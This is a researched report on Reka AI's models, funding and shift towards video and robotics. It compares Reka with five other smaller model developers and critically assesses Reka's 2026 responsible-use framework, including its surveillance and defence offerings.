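# Reka AI among the smaller model developers: strategy and safety record

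## What is Reka, and what does it build?

Reka is an AI company in San Francisco that trains its own models for text, images, video and sound, and has recently turned to robotics. Former researchers from DeepMind, Google and Meta founded it in 2022, and it has about fifty researchers and engineers. For a few months in 2024, its largest model came close to those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Reka has since stopped trying to match them on general ability. Its recent models are small and mostly for video and for machines that act in the physical world.

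### Training a model from scratch

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. To train one from scratch, a company starts with random parameters and gradually adjusts them as the model makes predictions across trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most companies that sell AI products instead pay to use another developer's model, or download a free one and tune it for their purpose. A company that trains from scratch controls every choice about data and design, but its model doesn't come with any safety work done by another developer.

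*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Reka trained Flash, a model with 21 billion parameters, on about 5 trillion tokens, and Edge, with 7 billion parameters, on about 4.5 trillion. Roughly a quarter of the data was related to code, and another quarter came from crawling the web. After this pretraining, the team tuned the models on examples of instructions with good answers. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model scores each answer roughly as a human rater would and the first model is trained to produce answers that score higher.

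The obvious cost of building models is chips. Flash and Edge each needed several hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors for several weeks, and at its peak Reka had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 of the older A100s. It leased them, which proved risky. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, a March 2024 post, Reka's co-founder Yi Tay complained of clusters that broke down every few hours and of vendors who delivered months late or accidentally deleted saved work. Ormazabal and colleagues reported that one provider's cluster of 100 chips had more than 30 failures a week at first and about 3 a week after it stabilized.

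Trial runs also cost money. A large laboratory tests recipes on a small model, then tries the best ones on larger models. Reka could not afford many such steps, so the team changed many settings at once in what Tay calls "Yolo" runs. He attributes their success largely to intuition the founders had developed in earlier jobs. This is one person's account of runs that happened to work, but it suggests that few start-ups attempt such training because they need both money for chips and people who have already learned to train models elsewhere.

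Reka is a second-tier AI developer, meaning that it trains its own general models from scratch but does not lead in capability. The term describes its market position, not its quality. A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable in the world at the time. The standard measure of the effort put into training a model is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used, and several laws set thresholds based on it.

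### Founders and first money

Dani Yogatama, the chief executive, and Cyprien de Masson d'Autume, the chief technology officer, both worked at DeepMind from 2016 to 2022, according to The Decoder. De Masson d'Autume worked there on the language model Gopher and the programming system AlphaCode. Tay, the chief scientist, came from Google Brain, where he helped develop PaLM 2, then Google's main language model. The other founders usually listed are Qi Liu and Mikel Artetxe, who had both worked at Meta.

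Reka launched publicly in June 2023, and reports differed on how much money it had raised. Hu's Reuters report, *AI model startup Reka raises $50 million led by DST Global*, gave the sum as $50 million and cited a source who put the company's value at about $300 million. Reka had no revenue at the time. The company's own *Announcing our $60M funding to Build Generative Models and Advance AI Research* (2023) gave the total as $60 million, and The Decoder reported $58 million. Reka most likely added two rounds together. Toews, a partner at Reka's first investor, Radical Ventures, writes in *Custom AI models for the enterprise* that the $50 million was a Series A round and that Radical had led a seed round the year before.

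In the Reuters report, Yogatama was already pitching small models. Reka would build large models and then distill them, which means training a small model to reproduce a large one's output. Its later turn to small models was therefore less of a change than it might seem. The report also covered Snowflake, a data-storage company that invested in the round. Snowflake's rival Databricks had just bought the model developer MosaicML for $1.3 billion. A Snowflake executive told Hu that his company saw no need for a similar acquisition, but within a year it was negotiating to buy Reka.

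### How close Core came

Reka released Flash in February 2024 and Core, its largest model, in April. All of Reka's models were multimodal, taking in images, video and audio as well as text. The company had 22 people when Core came out, according to VentureBeat. Customers could use Core over the internet, at $10 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output, or run it on their own machines. Early users included Snowflake, Oracle and the national programme AI Singapore.

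Ormazabal and colleagues set Core beside the leading models of that spring:

| Test | Reka Core | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.2 | 86.4 | 86.8 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.2 | 92.0 | 95.0 | 94.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 76.8 | 76.5 | 84.9 | 74.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2 | 38.1 | 50.2 | 35.7 |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 56.3 | 56.8 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
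| Perception-Test (questions about video) | 59.3 | – | – | 54.7 |

Core scores about the same as GPT-4 on nearly every test and clearly below Claude 3 Opus on the hardest questions. These comparisons are uncertain because Reka copied its rivals' scores from other publications instead of rerunning the tests, and most of the GPT-4 scores are for an older version of that model. Core had also not finished training, so its final scores might be higher.

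Reka also ran a blind comparison, using questions it had put together and raters from an outside data company. The raters graded up to four answers to the same question about an image without knowing which model had produced each one. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, came first with an Elo rating of 1201. Core came second with 1130, and Claude 3 Opus came fourth with 1073, just behind Reka's own Flash. On the usual scale for Elo, a rating system from chess, the 71-point gap between GPT-4V and Core means GPT-4V would win about 60% of the time. In text-only chat, Core placed third, 136 points behind GPT-4 Turbo, which means it would lose more than two of every three contests between them.

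The better evidence came from the LMSYS leaderboard, which Reka did not run. Members of the public vote there between two anonymous answers, and Core entered the ranking in seventh place in May 2024. *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a Latent Space podcast episode with Tay as guest, came with a comparison of headcounts: about 600 people at OpenAI at the time of GPT-4, 950 co-authors on Google's Gemini, and 20 employees at Reka.

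The models in that table are several generations old, and Reka now makes much more modest claims about its own models. It compares its current Edge model only with others of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a class far below the frontier in general ability. In April 2026 Reka published *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a test of whether models can detect violations of physics in synthetic video, such as a ball passing through a wall. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best, with only 39.5%.

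### A failed sale, a departure and new money

The same month that Core entered the leaderboard, Snowflake was in talks to buy Reka for more than $1 billion, over three times its valuation a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Talks to Acquire Reka AI Said to Fizzle With No Deal* (2024) reported on 22 May that the talks had collapsed. SiliconANGLE's *Multimodal AI startup Reka AI raises $110M at $1B valuation* (2025) cites a later Bloomberg report that the two companies had decided to stay separate. Snowflake remained an investor and customer.

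Tay left towards the end of 2024. In his farewell post, *Returning to Google DeepMind*, he wrote that he saw himself as more a scientist than a founder and that the start-up years had damaged his health. He did not cite a quarrel. Losing its chief scientist was significant for Reka, which had built Core with a technical team of fewer than 15. Yogatama, Liu and Artetxe were still on the company's website in the spring of 2026. De Masson d'Autume was not among the seven people named there, but the site also left out more than forty colleagues, so his absence does not show that he had left.

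In July 2025 Reka announced that it had raised $110 million from investors including Nvidia and Snowflake, at a valuation of $1 billion. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had grown from 20 to 50 employees in a year. By then its main products were applications built on its models. Reka described Reka Vision as a system for searching and reasoning over large collections of video, and named the picture agency Shutterstock and Turing Video as customers. Reka Research answers questions by searching the web and a client's private documents.

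Reka's total funding is hard to determine. In a profile of Tay for Nanyang Technological University, Hio (2024) put it at $110 million in November 2024, eight months before the company announced a round of the same size. Either Reka had raised well over $200 million by the summer of 2025, or the announced round included money that had arrived earlier. A third-party directory entry, labindex's *Reka*, lists $168 million, the sum of the 2023 and 2025 figures. Any of these totals would be very small for a company that trains its own models.

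### Smaller models on other people's machines

After the Snowflake talks, Reka moved away from frontier models and towards image and video applications for businesses, according to DigitalToday's summary of reporting by The Information. Model size matters a good deal for such customers. A model with 21 billion parameters, stored at the common 16 bits each, takes up about 42 gigabytes of memory, more than most consumer graphics cards have. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model would need about 10.5 gigabytes but lose some accuracy. For Flash 3.1, the version of mid-2025, Reka reported that its quantization method lowered scores on hard reasoning tests by an average of 1.6 points, compared with 6.7 for the next best method.

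Small models suit on-premises deployment, in which the customer runs the model on its own machines, and air-gapped deployment, in which those machines have no outside connection. Banks, hospitals and armed forces like these arrangements because their data stays in-house. The developer therefore normally doesn't see what users ask the model to do.

Reka has also released some models with open weights, which means that anyone may download the parameters and run them, and the developer no longer controls their use. When Core came out, Yogatama told VentureBeat that the company had no plans to open-source its technology, but by March 2025 it had released Flash 3 with open weights. According to labindex, the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification. Reka later released Flash 3.1 on the same terms.

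The current Edge, with 7 billion parameters, also has open weights. Reka offers it for robots, offline car assistants, smart glasses, and spotting objects from drones. It turns each tile of an image into only 64 tokens, which keeps computation low enough for battery-powered devices. Reka advertises average response times 2.4 times faster than those of similarly sized models, a more modest claim than those it made in 2024.

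### Moonvalley and Rho-1

In June 2026 Reka announced that it had combined with Moonvalley, a Toronto start-up that made video generators from licensed footage. Reka calls the deal a merger, but The Information reported it as an all-share acquisition by Reka, according to DigitalToday's summary. Moonvalley was a sizeable company itself, having raised $154 million. The Information saw the deal as a sign that independent model developers struggle to pay for computing power.

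Reka mainly gained people. Mateusz Malinowski and Mikołaj Bińkowski, who had worked at Google DeepMind on forerunners of Google's video model Veo, joined its research leadership. Reka now describes its mission as building AI that "reasons, simulates, and acts in the physical world", with uses from autonomous defence to media. Besides doing research, it sells access to models, a platform for processing video, and training data for robots. It has collected more than 10,000 hours of first-person video of household tasks for its own research.

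The first large result came on 5 October 2026, when Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) presented a research preview of a 19-billion-parameter model that the company had trained from scratch. Rho-1 understands and produces text, images and video. It also outputs actions for a robot, which Reka demonstrated in simulation. Most systems with this range are pipelines, in which a central model plans the work and passes pieces of it to specialists. Reka argues that each handoff takes time and that each specialist sees only a narrow request, not the rest of the conversation.

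Rho-1 generates text, images and video with a single network. One stream of processing handles text and finished images, while a second works on the image or clip being generated, which begins as noise. The two streams share attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier material, so a new image can depend on everything that came before it in the session. The model generates text by predicting the next token, and images by predicting how to get from noise to a clean image, in eight passes.

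Reka illustrates this with a recorded session of five requests. Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, turns the picture into a video of a drone approaching, changes the weather to a snowstorm, and explains how the two clips differ. The final answer is right, although the reasoning before it describes the first clip as sunny "with falling snow". Because Reka chose the session, it provides little evidence of how often the model fails.

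Reka competes in this field with NVIDIA, which is one of its main investors and makes the chips it trains on. Four months earlier, NVIDIA (2026) had launched Cosmos 3, an open model that likewise reasons about visual input and generates text, images, video, sound and robot actions.

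## How does Reka's strategy differ from those of Cohere, Mistral, AI21, Adept and Inflection?

Nvidia, which invests in Reka and supplies its chips, gives away a model that competes with Reka's. Other second-tier developers have a milder form of the same problem. Staying in the lead costs more every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had more than doubled annually since 2016. A company that falls behind can't simply charge slightly less for a slightly worse model, because someone else is probably offering one for free. Once a model's weights are public, any cloud company can run it, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity, which leaves nothing to pay for training the next model.

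Nvidia can afford to give models away because it earns its money from the chips that run them. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company launched another high-end open model, Nemotron 4, and encouraged customers to run such models themselves. Nvidia has also invested in all six companies compared here.

A smaller model developer can try to raise enough money to keep scaling. It can sell private deployment, in which customers run the model on machines they control and pay for installation, tuning and support. It can also specialize in something the leaders neglect, or join a larger company. Most of the six companies have tried more than one of these.

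### Cohere

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, has always sold mainly to businesses. In its submission to American senators, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Cohere distinguished itself from OpenAI and Anthropic by its data security and its independence, having taken no multi-billion-dollar investment from a technology giant. Its customers include the banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada, Fujitsu and PwC. Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies, attributes about 85% of Cohere's revenue to private deployments.

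Cohere sells its Command language models and North, a platform for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Command as open-source. Earlier versions such as Command R had open weights, but their licence ruled out commercial use, so a company could test the model for free but had to pay to use it commercially.

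Cohere's annual recurring revenue (its current contract income scaled up to a full year) rose from $62 million at the end of 2024 to $240 million at the end of 2025. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that it grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. If it was still below $240 million in September 2025, it would now be at most about $640 million. Cohere's customer count reportedly rose twentyfold to 300, which means it had only 15 customers a year before. That seems too few for a company with its income, so the count may cover only some kinds of contract.

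In October 2026 Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion. The announced valuation of C$35.7 billion seems to include the full amount. Dina reports that Bloomberg put the valuation without that money at US$20.5 billion, which is roughly triple the value a year earlier and at least 32 times recurring revenue. Investors are therefore paying mostly for future growth.

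Canada is one of those investors, with up to C$1.6 billion. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the government will receive shares, and Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030, and commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure in the country. The money will arrive in stages, with regular progress reports.

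The government is interested in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. In June, Fortune (2026) described Cohere and Mistral as two of the few prominent companies building large models outside the United States and China, two countries that together hold 90% of the world's computing power. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, argues that democracies should stop renting critical AI from a few foreign providers.

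Cohere is also trying to become partly European. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German developer of small language models for companies and government agencies. The combined company would keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, but regulators had not yet approved the deal when Deutscher reported it. Schwarz Group, a German retailer and already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in April, according to Fortune (2026).

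### Mistral

Three researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and it soon became known for its open-weight models. In September 2026, Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that Samsung led the round and the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. Mistral, like Cohere, has public funding, which began when France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, joined its first round in 2023.

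Mistral's revenue is less certain. Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers* cites an annualized figure of about $400 million in May 2026, but it greatly understates how much Mistral had raised, so its other numbers for the company may also be unreliable.

Open weights suit customers who worry about being cut off, because they would still have the model if Mistral failed or a government ordered the company to stop serving them. Mistral earns money by training custom models, selling an agent called Vibe, and renting out computing infrastructure, mainly to banks, governments, manufacturers and energy companies.

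Mistral's largest open model, Large 4, came out in October 2026 with a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. Even at 4 bits, the model would need seven chips. Anyone may download Large 4, but few organizations have the machines to run it well, and some of the rest will presumably pay Mistral to run it for them. Reka's Edge needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and 3.5 at 4 bits, so Reka can offer it for cars and robots.

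### Inflection and Adept

Inflection and Adept both stopped trying to build leading models independently in 2024, when they made licence-and-hire deals. In such a deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders and researchers without buying the start-up. Investors get some money back from the licence fee, and the start-up continues with its remaining staff.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. It raised about $1.5 billion and reached a valuation of $4 billion in 2023. Its product was Pi, a free conversational assistant for the public. In March 2024 Inflection announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute, and reported a million daily users. Less than two weeks later, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff left for Microsoft, which reportedly paid Inflection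 about $650 million, mostly for a licence. Pi had brought in almost no money, and the remaining company turned to business customers, launching a system for them with Intel that October. Inflection had not released the weights of its main models.

Adept, also founded in 2022, set out to build agents for office work that would operate ordinary software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. It raised about $415 million, at a valuation of over $1 billion in 2023, and released the weights of two small models. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and most of its employees moved to Amazon, which also licensed its technology. Adept said that training its own models would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money, and that it would continue with agent products for businesses. In 2025 Luan's group at Amazon released Nova Act, an agent for web browsers.

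These deals appeal to buyers partly because they may avoid a long merger review. This doesn't always work. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring from Inflection counted as a merger, though it then cleared it. Buyers still like the structure. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia was in early talks in October 2026 with Reflection AI, another model developer, and was considering such a deal to avoid a lengthy review.

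### AI21

AI21 is the oldest of these companies. Amnon Shashua, who had earlier founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, started it in Israel in 2017 with Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen. It sold language models to businesses and offered the public a writing assistant, Wordtune. Its later Jamba models had open weights and were designed to handle large amounts of text efficiently.

In 2023 AI21 raised money at a valuation of $1.4 billion. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* put its total funding at no more than $336 million in January 2026, while Orbach (2026), in *After layoffs of more than 60% of employees*, gave $636 million in July. The lower figure is probably right, because the difference equals the $300 million that AI21 had discussed with Nvidia and Google but never received. Industry estimates in Calcalist put AI21's annual revenue below $50 million for several years.

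By December 2025 AI21 was looking for a buyer at more than $2 billion, and some of the parties proposed hiring its talent and senior managers, according to Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*. No sale followed. In May 2026 the company dismissed 110 of its 180 employees and stopped developing Jamba. It also stopped selling language models on their own because they brought in too little revenue, according to ynetnews' *Amnon Shashua's AI firm cuts over 60% of staff*.

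AI21 kept Maestro, a system for tuning AI agents. An agent can use too many combinations of models, tools and settings to try by hand. Maestro learns to predict each combination's cost and chance of success, then runs simulations to find the best one. A company can sell such a system without training its own language models.

Accounts differ on what happened to the engineers. AI21 says it has only a commercial partnership with Nebius, a cloud-computing company that will use Maestro. Calcalist's sources say Nebius is paying tens of millions of dollars for the team, and that much of it will move to Nebius's offices. Six days before the layoffs, Nebius had agreed to license technology from another AI company, Clarifai, and hire its founder and core engineers (Paul, Weiss, *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai*, 2026). That deal makes the sources' account more plausible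 but doesn't confirm it.

Shashua told AI21 in July that he would leave, according to Calcalist's *Amnon Shashua to leave AI21 after nine years*. Shoham and Goshen stayed. In a November interview with the two of them, *We went through five stages of grief in an hour*, Gilad (2026) counted four changes of business focus since the company began. Their newest product has at least won support from Nvidia.

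### The six companies compared

| Developer | Founded | Latest known valuation | Main business | Open weights | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reka | 2022 | $1 billion (2025) | Video and robotics models | Small models | Independent; combined with Moonvalley |
| Cohere | 2019 | $20.5 billion before new money (2026) | Private deployment for companies and governments | Command models, some non-commercial | Raising money; merging with Aleph Alpha |
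| Mistral | 2023 | Over €21 billion (2026) | Custom models, agents and cloud computing | Many, including Large 4 | Independent and scaling up |
| AI21 | 2017 | $1.4 billion (2023) | Tuning of AI agents | Jamba, now halted | About 70 staff left after layoffs |
| Adept | 2022 | Over $1 billion (2023) | Agents for office software | Two small models | Most staff went to Amazon in 2024 |
| Inflection | 2022 | $4 billion (2023) | Consumer assistant, then business systems | None of its main models | Most staff went to Microsoft in 2024 |

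Reka has little money compared with Mistral and Cohere, the two companies that are still scaling up. Mistral's latest round alone was more than ten times Reka's total funding, by any published count. If the Canadian government pays in full for its stake in Cohere, it will spend more than Reka's entire valuation.

Reka shares one selling point with Cohere and Mistral: customers can keep the model and their data under their own control. Cohere and Mistral mostly sell this to organizations with servers and legal departments, for work with documents and code, while Reka increasingly sells it for cameras, vehicles and robots, where the model has to fit on a small device and may have no network connection. Reka is also based in San Francisco, so it has little to offer a government that wants an alternative to American suppliers.

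### One tier or several?

In 2023 the six companies looked fairly similar. Each trained its own general models with investors' money and hoped to get close to OpenAI. Only Cohere, Mistral and Reka still clearly fit the definition of a second-tier developer. AI21 has given up its language models, and Adept and Inflection lost most of the people who built theirs.

Even the three that remain have little in common. Cohere and Mistral have government backing and are spending billions to catch up with the leaders, while Reka no longer tries to match other developers on general ability. A rule or forecast written for "second-tier developers" could easily suit Mistral but make no sense for a company of Reka's size.

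Steady paying customers seem to have mattered more than a large early funding round or a good model in determining which companies lasted, though six companies are too few to prove a rule. Inflection had raised far more than Adept or Reka but was the first of the six to drop out. Cohere and Mistral had substantial revenue from businesses before their very large funding rounds in 2026, while AI21, which sold to similar customers, earned far less.

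### Is specializing a strategy or a retreat?

Reka did not have enough money to continue on its earlier path. If it spends what it has on a narrower problem, it has some chance of being the best at it. There also seems to be room for improvement in video. The leading models did badly on Reka's test of physical realism, although Reka designed the test, which may make its choice of field look better than it is. Size is also less of an advantage in Reka's market, since a trillion-parameter model won't fit in a pair of smart glasses.

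Adept is the main reason to doubt Reka's strategy. It specialized in agents in 2022 and was right that the industry would move toward them. Cohere's North, Mistral's Vibe and AI21's Maestro are all agent products. But Adept had to pay for its own models before the market for agents had developed, and larger companies began building agents too. Reka could be right about robots and run out of money in the same way. Nvidia already competes in that field with Cosmos 3, and doesn't need to make a profit on it.

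AI21 also considered itself a specialist, promising businesses more reliable answers than a general-purpose model would give. That specialty is weak because general models also become more reliable as they improve. Reka's is more durable because a robot's limited memory and battery will remain a constraint however good the largest models get.

Reka turned away from frontier models after the Snowflake talks failed, which suggests a retreat, although its chief executive had been promoting small models since 2023. It was probably still the right decision, given what happened to the companies that ran out of money trying to keep up. The greater risk now is that Reka won't stay specialized. Calcalist blames AI21's troubles partly on having too many lines of business at once, and Reka has only about fifty researchers and engineers to divide between video search, robot data and Rho-1.

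## What has Reka promised about responsible use, and how far can it be checked?

Until July 2026, Reka's technical report, model cards and customer terms contained very little about safety. That month Reka (2026) issued a detailed framework for responsible AI, with a list of forbidden uses and a procedure for approving risky ones. Most of the framework is sensible. But Reka sells models that run on other people's machines, where it often can't see what they do, and it hasn't promised to publish evidence that it follows the procedure.

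### The record before July 2026

In their 2024 report on Reka's Core, Flash and Edge models, Ormazabal and colleagues use "aligned" mainly to refer to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which other Reka models scored the answers. They don't say whether harmful answers received low scores. The report has no safety section and reports no tests for harmful output or red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

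Reka's comparison of text chat used more than 1,000 prompts on knowledge, creative writing, reasoning, code and work with supplied documents. No category covered requests that a model should refuse. The report also included three medical tests, on which Core averaged 81.3% and GPT-4 81.0%. These tests measure whether a model picks the right answer to a set question, not how it responds to a patient asking for advice.

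In the model card for Flash 3, the page of notes that comes with the downloadable model, Reka warned that the model "has not undergone extensive alignment or persona training". The warning is honest but vague, since alignment could mean anything from politeness to refusing dangerous requests. In the same card, Reka advertises Flash 3 as the model behind Nexus, a platform for "AI workers" that browse the web, run code and read a company's internal files. Such a system can do more damage than a chatbot, and the card has no safety results for Flash 3 in either use.

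The next version, Flash 3.1, has had an outside assessment, though it concerns openness. The European Open Source AI Index's *Reka Flash* (2026) records that Reka published the final weights but no training data, training code or scientific paper. It rates the model card as sparse and found no datasheet, the document in which a developer explains where its data came from and what is wrong with it. The thin documentation matters beyond the free download because Reka built both Reka Research and Reka Vision on versions of Flash 3.1 (Reka, 2025).

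The card for the current Edge, *reka-edge-2603*, which a user has copied to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has no safety section either. It does include a relevant result from VideoHallucer, which tests whether a model reports things that aren't in a video. Edge scored 59.57, better than two models of similar size but worse than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 66.78. This matters for security cameras, because a falsely reported event could send a guard after someone.

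Reka's *Business Terms* (2024) prohibit customers from using prompts or outputs that are deceptive, discriminatory, "unethical" or illegal, among other things. Reka may monitor customers' use and suspend them. The terms have no clause on weapons or face recognition, and the ban on anything "unethical" is too broad to give customers much idea in advance of what it forbids. For individuals, the conduct rules in Reka's *Terms of Use* (2025) cover spam, scraping and training other models on Reka's output, but they don't cover weapons or face recognition either. Reka reserves the right to monitor what individuals do but accepts no duty to do so.

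### The July 2026 framework

It is unclear how much of the framework was in force when it came out. In a note, Reka calls it a "proposed policy framework" and cautions that words such as "must" don't mean every control already exists. But the same note refers to the time "when this policy was approved", and a later section describes a governance process that Reka already "operates". No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

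Reka attaches risk to uses more than to models. A search for "a suspicious person" is harmless in a film archive, but the same words could set guards on an innocent passenger. Reka therefore promises to put every use into one of four classes before the system gets access to production data:

| Class | What falls in it | What Reka requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Uses on the list of bans, or with risks that Reka can't reduce enough | Refusal |
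| High risk | Monitoring public spaces, physical safety, work close to law enforcement, sensitive data | Formal assessment and senior approval |
| Moderate risk | Limited consequences and data, with meaningful human review | Approval by a responsible owner and suitable tests |
| Low risk | Internal experiments and low-stakes help with non-sensitive data | Basic security, documentation and use controls |

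The ban on face recognition is among Reka's firmest commitments. It covers matching faces, keeping watchlists, and using facial or other biometric signals to follow one person from camera to camera. It doesn't cover following someone by their clothing, such as a red coat. For persistent tracking, Reka separately requires a new review and will reject tracking that is inconsistent with the framework.

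Reka also rules out weapons targeting, social scoring, predictive policing, and rating how dangerous people are from their appearance or associations. An AI alert may not be the sole basis for an arrest, a fine, the use of force, or the refusal of a job, a loan or a public service. The word "sole" limits this rule considerably. A guard could distrust a passenger because of an alert, find a second, weak reason to detain him, and still comply. Reka qualifies its rule on reading emotions and intentions in the same way.

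A high-risk use must meet seven conditions. It needs a legitimate, documented purpose. Reka must review data rights, privacy and security, and the system must meet agreed standards for performance, fairness and resistance to misuse. The customer's operators must be trained, and the customer must accept restrictions on use and cooperate with audits. Arrangements for monitoring, incidents and withdrawal must be working. Finally, someone must accept the remaining risk.

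That someone is Yogatama, the chief executive, or a person he appoints. Reka also says that whoever accepts a high risk should not be solely the project's commercial owner, and that nobody may waive a gate to meet a sales deadline. Employees may take concerns to him or another executive, and a credible concern can pause a launch. These rules are useful, but a chief executive has to sign customers and raise money, so he is never a neutral judge of a large contract. The framework involves the board only "where appropriate" and gives nobody outside management a clear power to overrule him.

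### An alert at a turnstile

Reka gives the example of a camera that reports when someone has crossed over a turnstile. If a transit company wanted this in its stations, the use would be high risk because it involves a public space and could lead to fines.

First, the project's owner writes a use-case record. It defines the event as something anyone could see on the video: "A person crossed over or under the turnstile barrier." Reka advises caution with "possible fare evader" because that asks the model to judge the person. The record also lists the cameras and hours, who receives the alerts, what staff may do, where passengers can complain, how long the company keeps the clips, and which less intrusive methods it considered. Reka and the transit company each name someone responsible.

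The system then runs in shadow mode, producing alerts that nobody acts on. The pilot has to cover the lighting, crowds, clothing and mobility aids that the cameras will record in regular use. Reviewers can then measure how often the model was wrong and check whether it was wrong more often about some groups, such as people on crutches.

A hypothetical example shows why this stage matters. Suppose 100,000 people pass the barriers in a day and 1,000 of them jump over. A model that catches 95% of the jumpers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will produce 950 correct alerts and 990 false ones. It classifies about 99% of passengers correctly, yet more than half of its alerts are wrong. Reka sensibly doesn't accept overall accuracy on its own, but it sets no general limit on false alerts, so each project decides what is good enough, if possible before the final tests.

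If the pilot goes well, the file goes to Yogatama or his delegate for a decision. Once the system is live, an operator receives each alert with the clip, the time, the camera and the definition of the event. The operator has to watch the clip and its context before anyone approaches the passenger. Reka and the transit company must also have agreed what independent evidence staff need before they act. Reka doesn't specify whether the clip would count as that evidence. If it does, the check is one person watching a few seconds of video, perhaps hundreds of times a day.

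The company may not check the passenger's face against a database or send out fines automatically. If it later moves the cameras or rewrites the instruction, it has to assess the change and test again, and a high-risk change needs new approval.

### What Reka can know

This procedure only works if Reka knows how a customer is using its technology. Reka promises not to "knowingly" build, sell, configure or support a forbidden use, and it requires approval before it "knowingly" supports a high-risk one. It acknowledges that it may see no prompts, outputs or logs from a customer's own machines. A transit company could license Edge to count passengers, then start using it to catch fare dodgers without telling Reka.

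Reka defends this arrangement as protecting privacy and customer control. A company that keeps its video on its own servers doesn't have to trust Reka with it. If Reka inspected every search, it would be watching the public through its customers' cameras. Reka also doesn't keep a list of banned words, since the same phrase can be innocent or harmful. It promises oversight in proportion to its size.

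The privacy argument is strong, but it doesn't rule out oversight of how customers use Reka's models. The customer can keep the logs and show them to an auditor, so no video has to leave the building. Reka already makes "audit cooperation" a condition of high-risk approval, which could serve much of the purpose of remote monitoring. The published business terms, which date from January 2024, don't include this condition, so Reka would need to update them or add it to individual contracts.

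Outsiders can check at least one promise against Reka's other published rules. In the framework, Reka promises not to train its general models on customers' content without explicit written authorization and an internal review. Reka's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which is a month older, allows training on what free users submit, except for material from Google Drive. Paying API users have to opt in to training. The two documents are consistent only if free users don't count as customers. The business terms are even harder to reconcile with the promise, since they allow Reka to use customers' content for "improving the Services".

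### Defence and surveillance

On its page for defence customers, Reka offers to analyse reconnaissance footage, pick out "entities of interest", and watch perimeters for unusual behaviour. The models can run air-gapped and without sending usage data back, and customers can train them further on classified images. This version of the page predates the framework, so Reka may have changed it since.

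Very little of this breaks the weapons ban. Reka forbids using its technology to aim or fire a weapon, to help select targets even with a human nominally "in the loop", or to make decisions intended to injure or kill. It doesn't forbid military customers, and guarding a fence isn't targeting. Looking for "behavioural anomalies" fits poorly with the framework's advice against vague instructions such as "person behaving abnormally", but the framework doesn't ban such instructions.

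Reconnaissance is harder to classify, because an army may film a road either to keep its convoy out of an ambush or to decide whom to strike. In both cases the model finds a vehicle or a person in hours of footage, but in the second it would probably count as a forbidden targeting component. Without telemetry, Reka couldn't tell which of the two uses was taking place.

A civilian use of Edge raises a similar problem. Reka describes a drone that runs the model offline during "search-and-rescue or reconnaissance operations". The drone distinguishes survivors from debris, records their coordinates and hovers above them to guide ground teams. This is a good use of a small model, but the same capabilities are much of what someone would need to build a targeting system.

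Reka promises an initial conversation with each defence customer and an assessment of the "target use case" before any pilot, so it could hardly claim not to know what the customer had planned. These steps don't cover what happens later, if the plans change or the customer retrains the model on images that Reka will never see.

The most direct contradiction is between Reka's defence page and its own contract. The page offers models for "mission-critical visual intelligence", while the 2024 business terms exclude use in a customer's "time-critical or mission-critical functions". Defence customers presumably sign separate agreements, which would resolve the conflict legally, but the two statements are confusing for anyone else trying to judge whether the models are suitable for critical work.

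In its announcement of the Moonvalley merger, less than six weeks before the framework, Reka listed "autonomous defense" among the uses of its models without defining the term. It could mean a weapon that finds its own targets, which the framework forbids, or a patrol drone that raises an alarm, which the framework probably allows after a high-risk review.

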